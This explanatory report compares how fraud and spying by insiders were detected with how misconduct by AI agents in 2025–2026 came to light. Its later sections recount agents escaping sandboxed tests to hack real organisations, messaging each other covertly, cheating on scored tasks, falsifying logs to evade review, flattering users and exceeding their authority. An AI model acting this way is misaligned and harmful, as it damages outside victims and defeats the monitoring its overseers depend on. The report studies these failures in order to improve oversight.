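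Ana Montes received ten special recognitions at the Defense Intelligence Agency, including one that CIA director George Tenet presented to her in 1997. Her work had also earned her a place on a programme for outstanding analysts, which let her travel to Cuba to study its armed forces. Her good appraisals were useful to Havana because they widened her access.

The Justice Department's Inspector General described Hanssen as a mediocre agent with strong technical ability and weak managerial skills, who generally received average to favourable evaluations. The FBI rechecked his background only once in his 25 years there and never asked him to take a polygraph.

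Ames had a worse record. After his first foreign posting, in Ankara, his superiors thought him unsuited to fieldwork, and the Senate committee's assessment describes years of heavy drinking, late paperwork and careless security. He once left a briefcase of classified material on a New York subway train. The CIA still put him in charge of its Soviet counterintelligence branch. His managers may have judged his work quite accurately, but they attributed the problems to laziness and drink, which are much more common than treason.

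Poor ratings are not much of a warning sign among ordinary fraudsters either. In the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 12 per cent of offenders had received a poor performance evaluation before or during the fraud. Including fear of losing the job, a refused promotion and similar troubles raises the share to 45 per cent. As with the behavioural warning signs, the survey has no comparable figure for honest employees.

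Suppose only 6 per cent of honest staff get a poor evaluation. If 1 employee in 100 is committing fraud, someone with a poor evaluation has about a 2 per cent chance of being a fraudster, compared with 0.94 per cent for everyone else. A manager who investigated only the poorly rated staff would miss 88 per cent of the fraudsters.

### Why good results reveal little about loyalty

How much a good result should change anyone's opinion depends on how often loyal and disloyal people achieve one:

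odds of disloyalty after a good result = odds before × P(good result | disloyal) ÷ P(good result | loyal).

Copying a document does not make an analyst's next paper any worse, so a spy like Montes is about as likely to get good appraisals as a loyal colleague. Even many good appraisals therefore barely change the odds that she is a spy.

A trader can get good results by inventing them, so disloyal traders may do better than honest ones. Suppose that 1 trader in 1,000 is hiding something, and that half of those who do so rank in the top tenth by profit. The chance that a trader in the top tenth is hiding something is then

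0.001 × 0.5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. An excellent result makes misconduct five times as likely as it was before, but 199 out of 200 top traders are still honest. Few managers would want to treat their best people as suspects on those odds.

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale in Paris, hid enormous bets on European share indices until January 2008. *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's own inspectors, puts the trading earnings he declared at €7 million in 2006 and €43 million in 2007, when he brought in 59 per cent of his desk's total. He ranked 15th among the 143 traders in his division in proprietary trading, which means trading with the bank's own money. His bonus for 2006 was €60,000, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*. For 2007 he asked for €600,000 and got half.

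The size of these earnings was a weak clue, but their source was a better one. Kerviel attributed €25 million of his 2007 earnings to a single strategy, which involved buying options that rival banks had priced too cheaply. The inspectors later found that he and a colleague had done about €916 million of this business at an average margin of 0.6 per cent, which gives

€916 million × 0.006 ≈ €5.5 million.

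Kerviel's share was about €3.1 million, an eighth of what he declared. A manager could have noticed the gap by asking how the strategy made so much money. The inspectors already knew there was a fraud and rebuilt the figures trade by trade, but a much rougher estimate would have shown a gap that large.

His declared earnings also left out most of what he had made. By the end of 2007 his unauthorised positions had earned about €1.5 billion, so a reviewer looking only for losses would have found none. He hid the profit because he could not have explained it.

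The one warning in Kerviel's appraisals was his reluctance to take holidays. A senior manager raised it in the 2006 and 2007 appraisals and on two other occasions, but accepted Kerviel's explanation that it had to do with his father's death.

### The SEC and Markopolos's warnings

Harry Markopolos also began with results and asked whether they were possible. Madoff said he bought shares in the large companies of the S&P 100 index and protected them against a fall with put options. Markopolos guessed how much money Madoff managed and worked out how many puts this would take. Even on his lowest estimate, $20 billion, Madoff would have needed more S&P 100 puts than existed on the exchange. Madoff could have said he traded options privately with banks, but then the banks would have had records of the trades.

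Markopolos sent his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, 2001 and 2005, and others complained too. The Inspector General found in 2009 that the agency had "more than ample information" from detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints part of the findings, and Kotz (2009) presented them to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations connected with Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008, but never checked his trading with an independent third party.

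The staff did ask questions, but mostly about the wrong offence. Examiners in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just before carrying out clients' orders. Front-running requires real trades, but the examiners were looking for it in records Madoff had supplied of trades that never took place.

In May 2006 Madoff testified to the SEC's enforcement staff and gave them the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of American brokers. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected them to call the company and expose him within days, but nobody called. The account held less than $24 million of S&P 100 shares at the time, while his clients' statements showed billions.

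The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* reports no evidence that staff on these cases had improper ties to the Madoff family that influenced their work. It reaches the same conclusion about a former assistant director who had a relationship with Madoff's niece. The Inspector General is part of the SEC, but he criticized its competence so harshly in the same report that he seems unlikely to have been shielding his colleagues.

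The SEC's staff already had the account number, and a single enquiry would have settled the matter without anyone having to decide whether Markopolos was right. Warnings do look clearer in hindsight, the SEC had many other tips to deal with, and Madoff was a respected figure who had helped to build the stock market he traded on. This would be a good defence if checking had required months of work or an accusation against him.

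### How the bank closed Kerviel's alerts

Routine checks at Kerviel's employer repeatedly flagged his trades, even though it had no one like Markopolos. The inspectors counted 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008, defining an alert as an email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in his trading. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other ten. The total depends on the definition, and *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* counts 93.

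| Routine check | Alerts | What staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on market risk | 25 | Blamed recurring errors in recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and waited for the figures to return to normal |
| Monthly comparison of the trading desk's figures with the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones; managers did not react |
| Comparison of trades in the trading and back-office systems | 10 | Followed the procedure but did not verify his answers |
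| Unusual changes in account balances | 7 | Confirmed only that internal figures explained the balances |
| Checks on the details of new trades | 6 | Followed the procedure but did not verify his answers |
| Reconciliation with companies in the same group | 5 | Accepted that he had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement and clearing | 4 | Accepted that somebody would cancel or correct the trades |
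| Limits on exposure to one counterparty | 2 | Passed on his explanation without trying to understand it |
| Brokers' commissions | 1 | Checked that the fees matched the invoices |
| Capital that regulators require | 1 | Pursued the question until it exposed him |

Some of the anomalies were obvious. One invented trade was due to mature on a Saturday, when markets are closed. In June 2007 the reconciliation with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank, showed differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. The accountants asked the operations department for an explanation, as the rules required, but did not mention the amounts to their superiors.

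Kerviel was good at closing these queries. When somebody questioned one of his more than 1,000 false trades, he cancelled it, which made the discrepancy disappear. He also varied his methods so that he seldom had to deal with the same team twice, and forged seven emails to back up his stories. In July 2007, some control staff put a question to an assistant outside the trading desk, who asked Kerviel and repeated his answer unchanged. The answer looked to the control staff like confirmation from an independent department.

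Société Générale's inspectors found that staff had rarely broken procedures. Their task was to clear discrepancies, and a cancelled trade did that. The inspectors also found gaps in the checks. For example, nobody examined cancelled or modified trades, although the trader kept the fraud going by cancelling trades.

Supervision was weak as well. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him for two and a half months. In March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main set of accounts, and by the end of the month he had built up a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. The new manager had no trading experience. He monitored the desk's overall risk, which the false trades made look small, but never checked the database that listed each day's trades.

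The warning signs in Kerviel's file also appear in the files of many honest people, which is a reason for caution about concluding that any competent person would have seen the pattern. When the bank later looked for imitators, its inspectors searched its trading business worldwide for his techniques and for signs such as few holidays, letters from exchanges and fast-growing profits. They picked out 315 people for a closer look and, after interviews and checks on the trades, concluded that none had used his methods. Checking the trades themselves allowed the inspectors to tell these people apart from Kerviel.

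### The call that ended Kerviel's scheme

To keep his €1.5 billion profit out of the annual accounts at the end of 2007, Kerviel invented eight forwards (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date) that showed a matching loss. He named ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank, as the counterparty. In the first days of January he had the counterparty changed to an outside broker, probably because the accountants regularly compared the books of companies within the group. But the bank measured the risk that outside firms might not pay, which it did not do for its own subsidiary, so the forwards now counted toward that risk.

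On 7 January 2008 the risk department's figures showed an exposure of about €2.3 billion to the broker. The number was so large that staff suspected an error. One employee asked Kerviel about it and later admitted she had not understood his reply. He cancelled the trades on the evening of 9 January, and the risk department closed the matter the next morning.

But by then the back office had sent a copy of its records to the accounting division, which needed them to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. Kerviel could remove trades from the live system but not from the copy. On 15 January the accountants found that the eight forwards added €3 billion to the risks the bank had to cover with capital.

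Several of them questioned him over the next two days and could not make sense of his answers. At a meeting on 17 January he learned that the problem arose because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker. He then said that the real counterparty was another bank, which would have cut the figure to about €390 million. On 18 January he supplied forged emails to support this. That evening a colleague from the trading division proposed calling the other bank, and on Saturday 19 January the call showed that the trades did not exist.

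The next day the bank discovered that Kerviel had bet €49 billion on share indices. It sold the position over three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the profit he had hidden.

Under the initial-force rule, a routine record check triggered the discovery. No cash crisis forced it, and nobody had informed on him. But it came 19 months after the earliest alert, and at the time of that alert his hidden positions were still below €140 million. The bank could have made a similarly simple call about many of his earlier trades.

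### Rusnak's unconfirmed options

John Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. *Rusnak's fraudulent trading strategy revealed* describes his method, which the banking specialist Eugene Ludwig reconstructed for the parent company. Rusnak entered two invented yen options at the same time, one that Allfirst had supposedly sold and a similar one that it had supposedly bought. If each had a price of $10 million, the two payments cancelled out and no money had to change hands. But the sold option expired within a day, while the bought one lasted about a month. After the first day, the books showed a $10 million asset with no matching debt, which could hide a real loss of $10 million.

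Anyone who understood options could have seen that such a pair made no sense. A one-month option should cost more than a one-day option, and no real counterparty would let a valuable option lapse without collecting the money. But Allfirst's reporting system ignored one-day options, according to the website The CFO. Rusnak also persuaded someone in the back office that the trades didn't need confirming because they had no effect on the bank's cash. Confirming them would have meant staying late to phone Tokyo or Singapore.

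The other safeguards were hardly better. In August 2000 an internal audit tested only one of the 63 currency options on the books, about half of which were bogus. If the auditors had picked five at random, the chance of getting only genuine ones would have been less than 3 per cent. Allfirst also checked the value of Rusnak's positions against exchange rates every day, but WatersTechnology's *Allfirst's Rusnak Manipulated Reuters Data* reports that he supplied the rates himself, so this was not a true record check. Ludwig considered the failure to confirm every trade the most serious lapse, according to The Irish Times' *Signs of Allfirst fraud were there in abundance but nobody noticed*.

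In January 2002 Allfirst's treasurer decided to close Rusnak's positions. According to Finance Train's *AIB*, staff then found 12 option trades with Asian counterparties that nobody had confirmed. They contacted the counterparties and learned that the trades did not exist. Rusnak promised to get confirmations from his brokers, and by the next morning he had left 12 on a back-office desk. The staff thought they looked bogus, and Rusnak had in fact forged them. The bank put its losses at $691 million.

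It is less clear what prompted the check than what proved the fraud. Allfirst officials said that Rusnak's insistence on more cash had prompted a treasury official to go back over his trades, according to The Irish Times' *Comfortable US family bank image shattered*. On that account, his need for money led to the review, and the missing confirmations then exposed him. Allfirst could have noticed they were missing at any time in the previous years.

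### The accountant at UBS and the auditors at WorldCom

At UBS in London, Kweku Adoboli traded exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. The bank paid him a £250,000 bonus for 2010. He hid unauthorised bets behind invented trades that were not due to settle for some time, much as Kerviel had done.

In the summer of 2011 William Steward, an accountant in the team that checked the traders' figures, began asking why some of Adoboli's trades had not settled. Adoboli's explanations did not satisfy him, and he kept asking. On 14 September Adoboli left the office and sent Steward an email admitting that he had invented trades. UBS lost about $2.3 billion. The bank later acknowledged that its systems had already detected unexplained activity, but that nobody had investigated it properly.

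The timing of Adoboli's email suggests that the accountant's questions led him to confess, though his losses were growing and he might have confessed before long anyway. Settlement is hard to fake because someone else has to deliver the shares or the money.

Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's admired chief financial officer, was responsible for its false accounts. The company paid other telephone companies to carry its calls, and these fees were ordinary running costs. In 2001 and early 2002, Sullivan's accountants recorded $3.8 billion of these costs as equipment purchases so that the company could spread the expense over many years. Spreading an $800 million payment evenly over ten years, for example, reduces the first quarter's profit by $20 million instead of $800 million.

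Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which mostly studied how efficiently the business worked and reported partly to Sullivan. In May 2002 her team looked into capital spending after a colleague passed on a newspaper article about a former employee who had questioned it. One of the auditors, Gene Morse, searched the ledger and found about $500 million of supposed spending with no invoices or approvals. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she continued, and her team worked partly at night to avoid attention. In June the company's controller admitted that he had no documents to support the entries. WorldCom announced the misstatement on 25 June and filed for bankruptcy less than four weeks later.

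Whether this was routine oversight is debatable, because Cooper's team was doing a kind of audit it had not normally done. Under a strict reading of the initial-force rule, the credit might go to the former employee or the newspaper instead. Cooper's team was still the first to find the false entries, which the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed.

### Asking someone other than the suspect

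In all four cases, the suspect could create one side of a comparison but not the other. Kerviel could enter a bank's name in a trading system, but he could not make that bank confirm the trade. Sullivan could get his staff to enter $500 million of equipment in the ledger, but no supplier had sent an invoice for it.

However, an independent record leads to exposure only if somebody takes the discrepancy to whoever holds that record. In June 2007, a reconciliation of Kerviel's trades with the books of ClickOptions, a subsidiary, found differences of more than €1 billion. It did not expose him, because staff took the discrepancy back to people who relied on his word. At Allfirst, staff phoned the counterparties first, so they already had the counterparties' answers when Rusnak offered them his forged confirmations.

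Checks of this kind also clear innocent people. A trader whose counterparty confirms a trade has good evidence that he is telling the truth about it, whereas passing a polygraph did not clear Kelley, the CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected.

Intelligence agencies can seldom make such checks. Montes's employer could not ask Havana about her, and bank records, which helped to expose Ames, were of little use in her case because she took so little money.

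### The survey evidence for management review

Statistical evidence also supports routine oversight. In the fraud examiners' survey, 71 per cent of the organisations had management review when the fraud occurred. Their median loss was $84,000, compared with $186,000 at the others, a difference of 55 per cent. Their frauds also lasted a median of 10 months instead of 18, or 44 per cent less. None of the other 17 controls was associated with a larger difference in losses, and only surprise audits were associated with a larger difference in duration.

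The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners is right to say only that controls are "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection, because this comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for compulsory leave.

Hindsight may also distort the survey's results. Examiners reported what controls an organisation had at the time of the fraud, but they did so after investigating it. Someone who has just learned that a large theft went unnoticed for years may well conclude that the managers were not really reviewing anything.

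To see how much this could matter, suppose that examiners report 100 frauds of $50,000 and 100 of $200,000, and that 80 organisations in each group had management review. Review then made no difference to the size of the fraud. Now suppose that examiners of the large frauds describe half of those 80 reviews as absent, because they failed so badly. The survey would show

| | Frauds of $50,000 | Frauds of $200,000 | Median loss |
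| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review reported | 80 | 40 | $50,000 |
| No review reported | 20 | 60 | $200,000 |

and management review would appear to reduce losses by 75 per cent. Real examiners are unlikely to misjudge this often, but a milder version of the same error could account for part of the gap. The survey does not reveal how large a part. In 18 per cent of cases, examiners named a lack of management review as the main weakness behind the fraud, so many of them clearly had a view about it by the time they answered.

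The figures also don't show what the managers were reviewing. Management review includes checks of records as well as results, so any real benefit could come entirely from the record checks.

Even so, the gap is large, and it would be odd if none of it were real. Reviews can shorten frauds in a way that the counts of who came first would miss, for example when a manager's question makes an employee stop or prompts a colleague to report what he knows. But management review was the first to expose only 13 per cent of all the frauds. If every one of those occurred at the 71 per cent of organisations that had it, then it came first in about

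13 ÷ 71 ≈ 18 per cent

of the frauds there, and something else exposed the remaining four-fifths.

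## How misconduct by AI systems came to light in 2025 and 2026

Société Générale's inspectors had to rebuild Kerviel's trades one by one to find out what he had done. AI companies can keep a much fuller record of what their systems do. Many of these systems now work as agents, in which a language model carries out a long task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The developer can save every step, along with the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts.

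Output review means judging only the finished answer, code or score, much as a manager judges a trader by profits. Log review also involves reading the record of the steps the AI system took. The table shows what first revealed the misconduct in nine cases, and how long after it began.

| Case | What came first | Time to discovery | Type of discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery by ChatGPT, April 2025 | Complaints from users | About three days | Output review, by the public |
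| Claude models in the systems of three organisations, from April 2026 | The developer's search of past test runs | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Log review |
| Gemini in the systems of three companies, May 2026 | The testing contractor | Two to three months | Outsider, probably by log review |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on test tasks, June 2026 | An outside evaluator | During testing | Outsider's test |
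| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | The developer's search of past runs | 54 days at most | Log review |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | The victim's security monitoring | Five days at most | Outsider |
| Agents in a UK government test, July 2026 | An alert about outgoing data | Three days | Security monitoring |
| OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot, September 2026 | The developer, by an unclear route | Five days at most | Unclear |
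| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority, September 2026 | The developer's own tests | Before release | Targeted test |

Nine cases are too few to support percentages, and most of the accounts come from the developers. Eight of the nine arose in testing or training, often with safeguards switched off so that researchers could measure what a model could do. Misconduct in ordinary use may be rarer, or it may leave fewer records to search.

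### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. On 16 July, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production systems and moved through them over a weekend. The company uses a language model to sort warnings from its security tools, and several warnings together pointed to a break-in. Its staff then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They couldn't tell which model was behind the attack.

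OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, a security tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in the company's research systems, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these and had found the account holding the files in its own investigation.

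Each company had part of the evidence, and comparing the parts linked the two investigations, much as a call to another bank had exposed Kerviel's invented trades.

Under the initial-force rule, Hugging Face's monitoring was the trigger, because it revealed the break-in before anyone at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI would probably have discovered it a few days later even if Hugging Face had published nothing, since the login details in the agents' files would have led it to the victim. But the agents had already done the damage between 11 and 13 July. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it.

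### The warnings at OpenAI

The behaviour behind the break-in began more than two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run faced a task that it could not complete without the internet, and tried to get around the restrictions. Over the following weeks other agents began leaving each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI describes four occasions when its staff or systems detected something.

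| Date | What staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The behaviour continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July |
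| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The responders had identified the right agents by 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In July they fixed the weakness the agents had used but not whatever made the agents look for one, and within days of the restart the agents had found another. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Société Générale's staff had similarly cleared Kerviel's discrepancies one at a time.

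OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. How harshly to judge the staff depends partly on how many harmless alerts they handled in the same weeks. A large number would be a better excuse for the team that saw forbidden internet access in May than for the responders on 5 July, who knew that agents had taken over a service.

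### Scores that rewarded cheating

Output review gave no warning, because the results looked normal or even good. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In one training task, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and earned a positive score, so the training made such behaviour more likely. Barings made a similar mistake when it paid Leeson a bonus for invented profits, though a training score has a more direct effect than a bonus because it changes the model itself.

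OpenAI later reviewed millions of past runs, including their chains of thought, and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the break-in. Most of it was fairly minor, such as finding answers on public websites, but agents had also increasingly tried to get into parts of the system they weren't supposed to use. The reviewers knew what to look for, which nobody had known in the spring.

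The test behind the break-in, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security weaknesses. No model has ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A task that no model had solved was therefore

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

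times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

The scores could not have revealed this, because a run that ends without a correct answer gets the same score whether the agent gave up honestly or spent days looking for a way to cheat. Someone who had read a few dozen logs from the tasks that nobody could solve would have been much more likely to notice.

### Agents that falsified their logs

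Log review also has a weakness, because an agent may tamper with the log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of two people from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 logs. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

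In about 7 per cent of the evaluated logs, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record, though always on a small scale. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 90 logs were partly falsified. The agents' reasoning shows that they attempted this because they wrongly assumed the test's automatic scorer would read the logs and reject any answer obtained by cheating. An agent that expects its log to be reviewed therefore has a reason to falsify it. Kerviel similarly forged emails once the control staff began asking questions.

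OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's 7 per cent, unless OpenAI has a second record that the agents couldn't reach. OpenAI and METR agree that agents planned the tampering openly in their chains of thought, so a reviewer who read the reasoning as well as the list of actions had a good chance of noticing it.

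OpenAI also tested the automatic reviewer it offers to customers, a second model that examines risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging, but it means little without the rate of false alarms on harmless runs, because a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored even better.

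METR's investigation had limits. The logs were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had handled its alerts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

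### One discovery that led to others

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet too. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found suspicious logs on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second. In six runs, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations.

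Reading logs at random would have been a poor way to find six runs among 141,006. To have an even chance of opening at least one of them, a reviewer would have to read a share f of the logs, where

1 − (1 − f)⁶ = 0.5, so f ≈ 0.11,

or about 15,400 logs. Anthropic's search was quick because it looked for one particular sign. It could have run the same search months earlier, since the first incident dated from April.

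The two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model had uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic.

Anthropic had run these tests with Irregular, a contractor that builds test environments for several AI companies. In late July, after the news about Hugging Face, Irregular told Google that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but chose not to tell the public because the model had done no damage. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan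 Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The newspaper's questions led to the public disclosure, as Boyle's book did for Anthony Blunt, but Google had known about the breaches since late July. Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* notes that Google was by then one of the last big AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

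OpenAI also searched its own past runs, and by 12 August it had recorded another break-in. On 19 June Australian time, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved figures that were not public. The finished research would probably not have revealed the break-in, since a reader could have noticed it only by knowing which figures Medicare had never published.

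OpenAI took almost another month to tell the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

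Hugging Face's alarm therefore led to three other discoveries in the table, which is a reason not to treat them as independent evidence about which route works best. Enron's collapse similarly led to further discoveries when new auditors took over Arthur Andersen's clients. In both episodes, much of the evidence already existed, and people found it quickly once they had a reason to look. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Meta made a similar disclosure, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

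OpenAI said in early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, in which AI models review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Some may already have noticed a break-in without knowing whose agent was responsible, as Hugging Face had.

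Outsiders have also found behaviour that OpenAI had not made public. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, six groups of independent investigators discovered that the company's agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate during a test in which they were not allowed to post online. This did not involve hacking. OpenAI may already have known about the messages, but the public could not have learned the extent of the behaviour from the company's disclosures alone.

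### When an alert stopped the runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reacted much faster to a single alert than OpenAI had in June. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's log within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the misconduct to 25–28 July and lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

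Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, so nine in 43 is not a stable rate.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer read the code and rejected it, so output review by an outsider helped prevent the harm. That review did not expose the agent, though. AISI learned about the case from its own monitoring. It acknowledges that this was general security monitoring, and that a system built to watch the test as it ran could have noticed sooner.

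OpenAI also acted more firmly after its later incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company stopped that run and, as the Press Trust of India reported in September 2026, said it would pause other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. In June, its staff had responded to a warning about agents in the wrong place by letting the test continue.

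### What users noticed

Output review works well when the misconduct is in the output. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said the following month that its standard tests had gone well and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Once everyone had the update, anyone could see the problem by reading a few answers. Users complained in public, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update about three days after the release.

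In another case from ordinary use, the result looked fine. An Australian man asked an AI assistant to get him into a popular gym class. The assistant booked classes months earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from the waiting list, which he had not asked for and it could not undo. TechSpot tells the story from his perspective. ABC News reported it on 10 August 2026, and the next day the Australian government's cyber security agency cited it as an example of an agent achieving a goal in an unintended way (ASD, 2026).

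The man got what he wanted, so the assistant would have looked good if judged by its results. The customer who lost a place had a better reason to complain, but might well have blamed a mistake by the gym. Harm of this kind could be fairly common without anyone recording it as AI misconduct.

### What tests found before release

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model had cheated. METR got the higher figure by counting those tasks as successes, as a reviewer would who checked only whether the model had completed them.

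Cheating on a minority of tasks could produce a gap this wide. Suppose a model's honest success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. From 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, so honest success falls from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. If the model cheated its way through another 23 per cent of the 270-hour tasks, and the scorer counted these as successes, its time horizon would appear to be 270 hours.

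OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withheld it after alignment tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In such tests, developers check whether a model behaves as they intend by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. The FBI did something similar when its undercover agent approached Rocha, whom it already suspected, but developers can test every model without prior suspicion.

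This was the only case in the table in which a check for misaligned behaviour found the problem first and no outsider was harmed. It's hard to tell how often such tests succeed, because a model that passes them may later misbehave without anyone noticing. Developers also have little reason to publicise problems they corrected before release, so the public record probably understates how much their tests find.

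### Misaligned aims or wrong assumptions

The developers disagree about whether these incidents were misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Google did not consider the Gemini incidents misalignment, because the model stopped once it recognised that it was inside real companies. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and called its incidents closer to an operational failure. Its instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

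Anthropic's explanation fits some of its runs better than others. In all four runs with Opus 4.7, the model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the model continued. In another incident, Mythos 5's reasoning noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it found that its target was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, since each model had a different task.

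AISI, too, found mixed evidence on whether the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It found that a mistake in some task instructions had made it look impossible to solve the challenge without breaking the rules, but agents in other runs broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

A company has an interest in whether an incident is blamed on the test or the model, since a badly configured test is much easier to fix than a model that breaks rules to get a result. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents, including whether training caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

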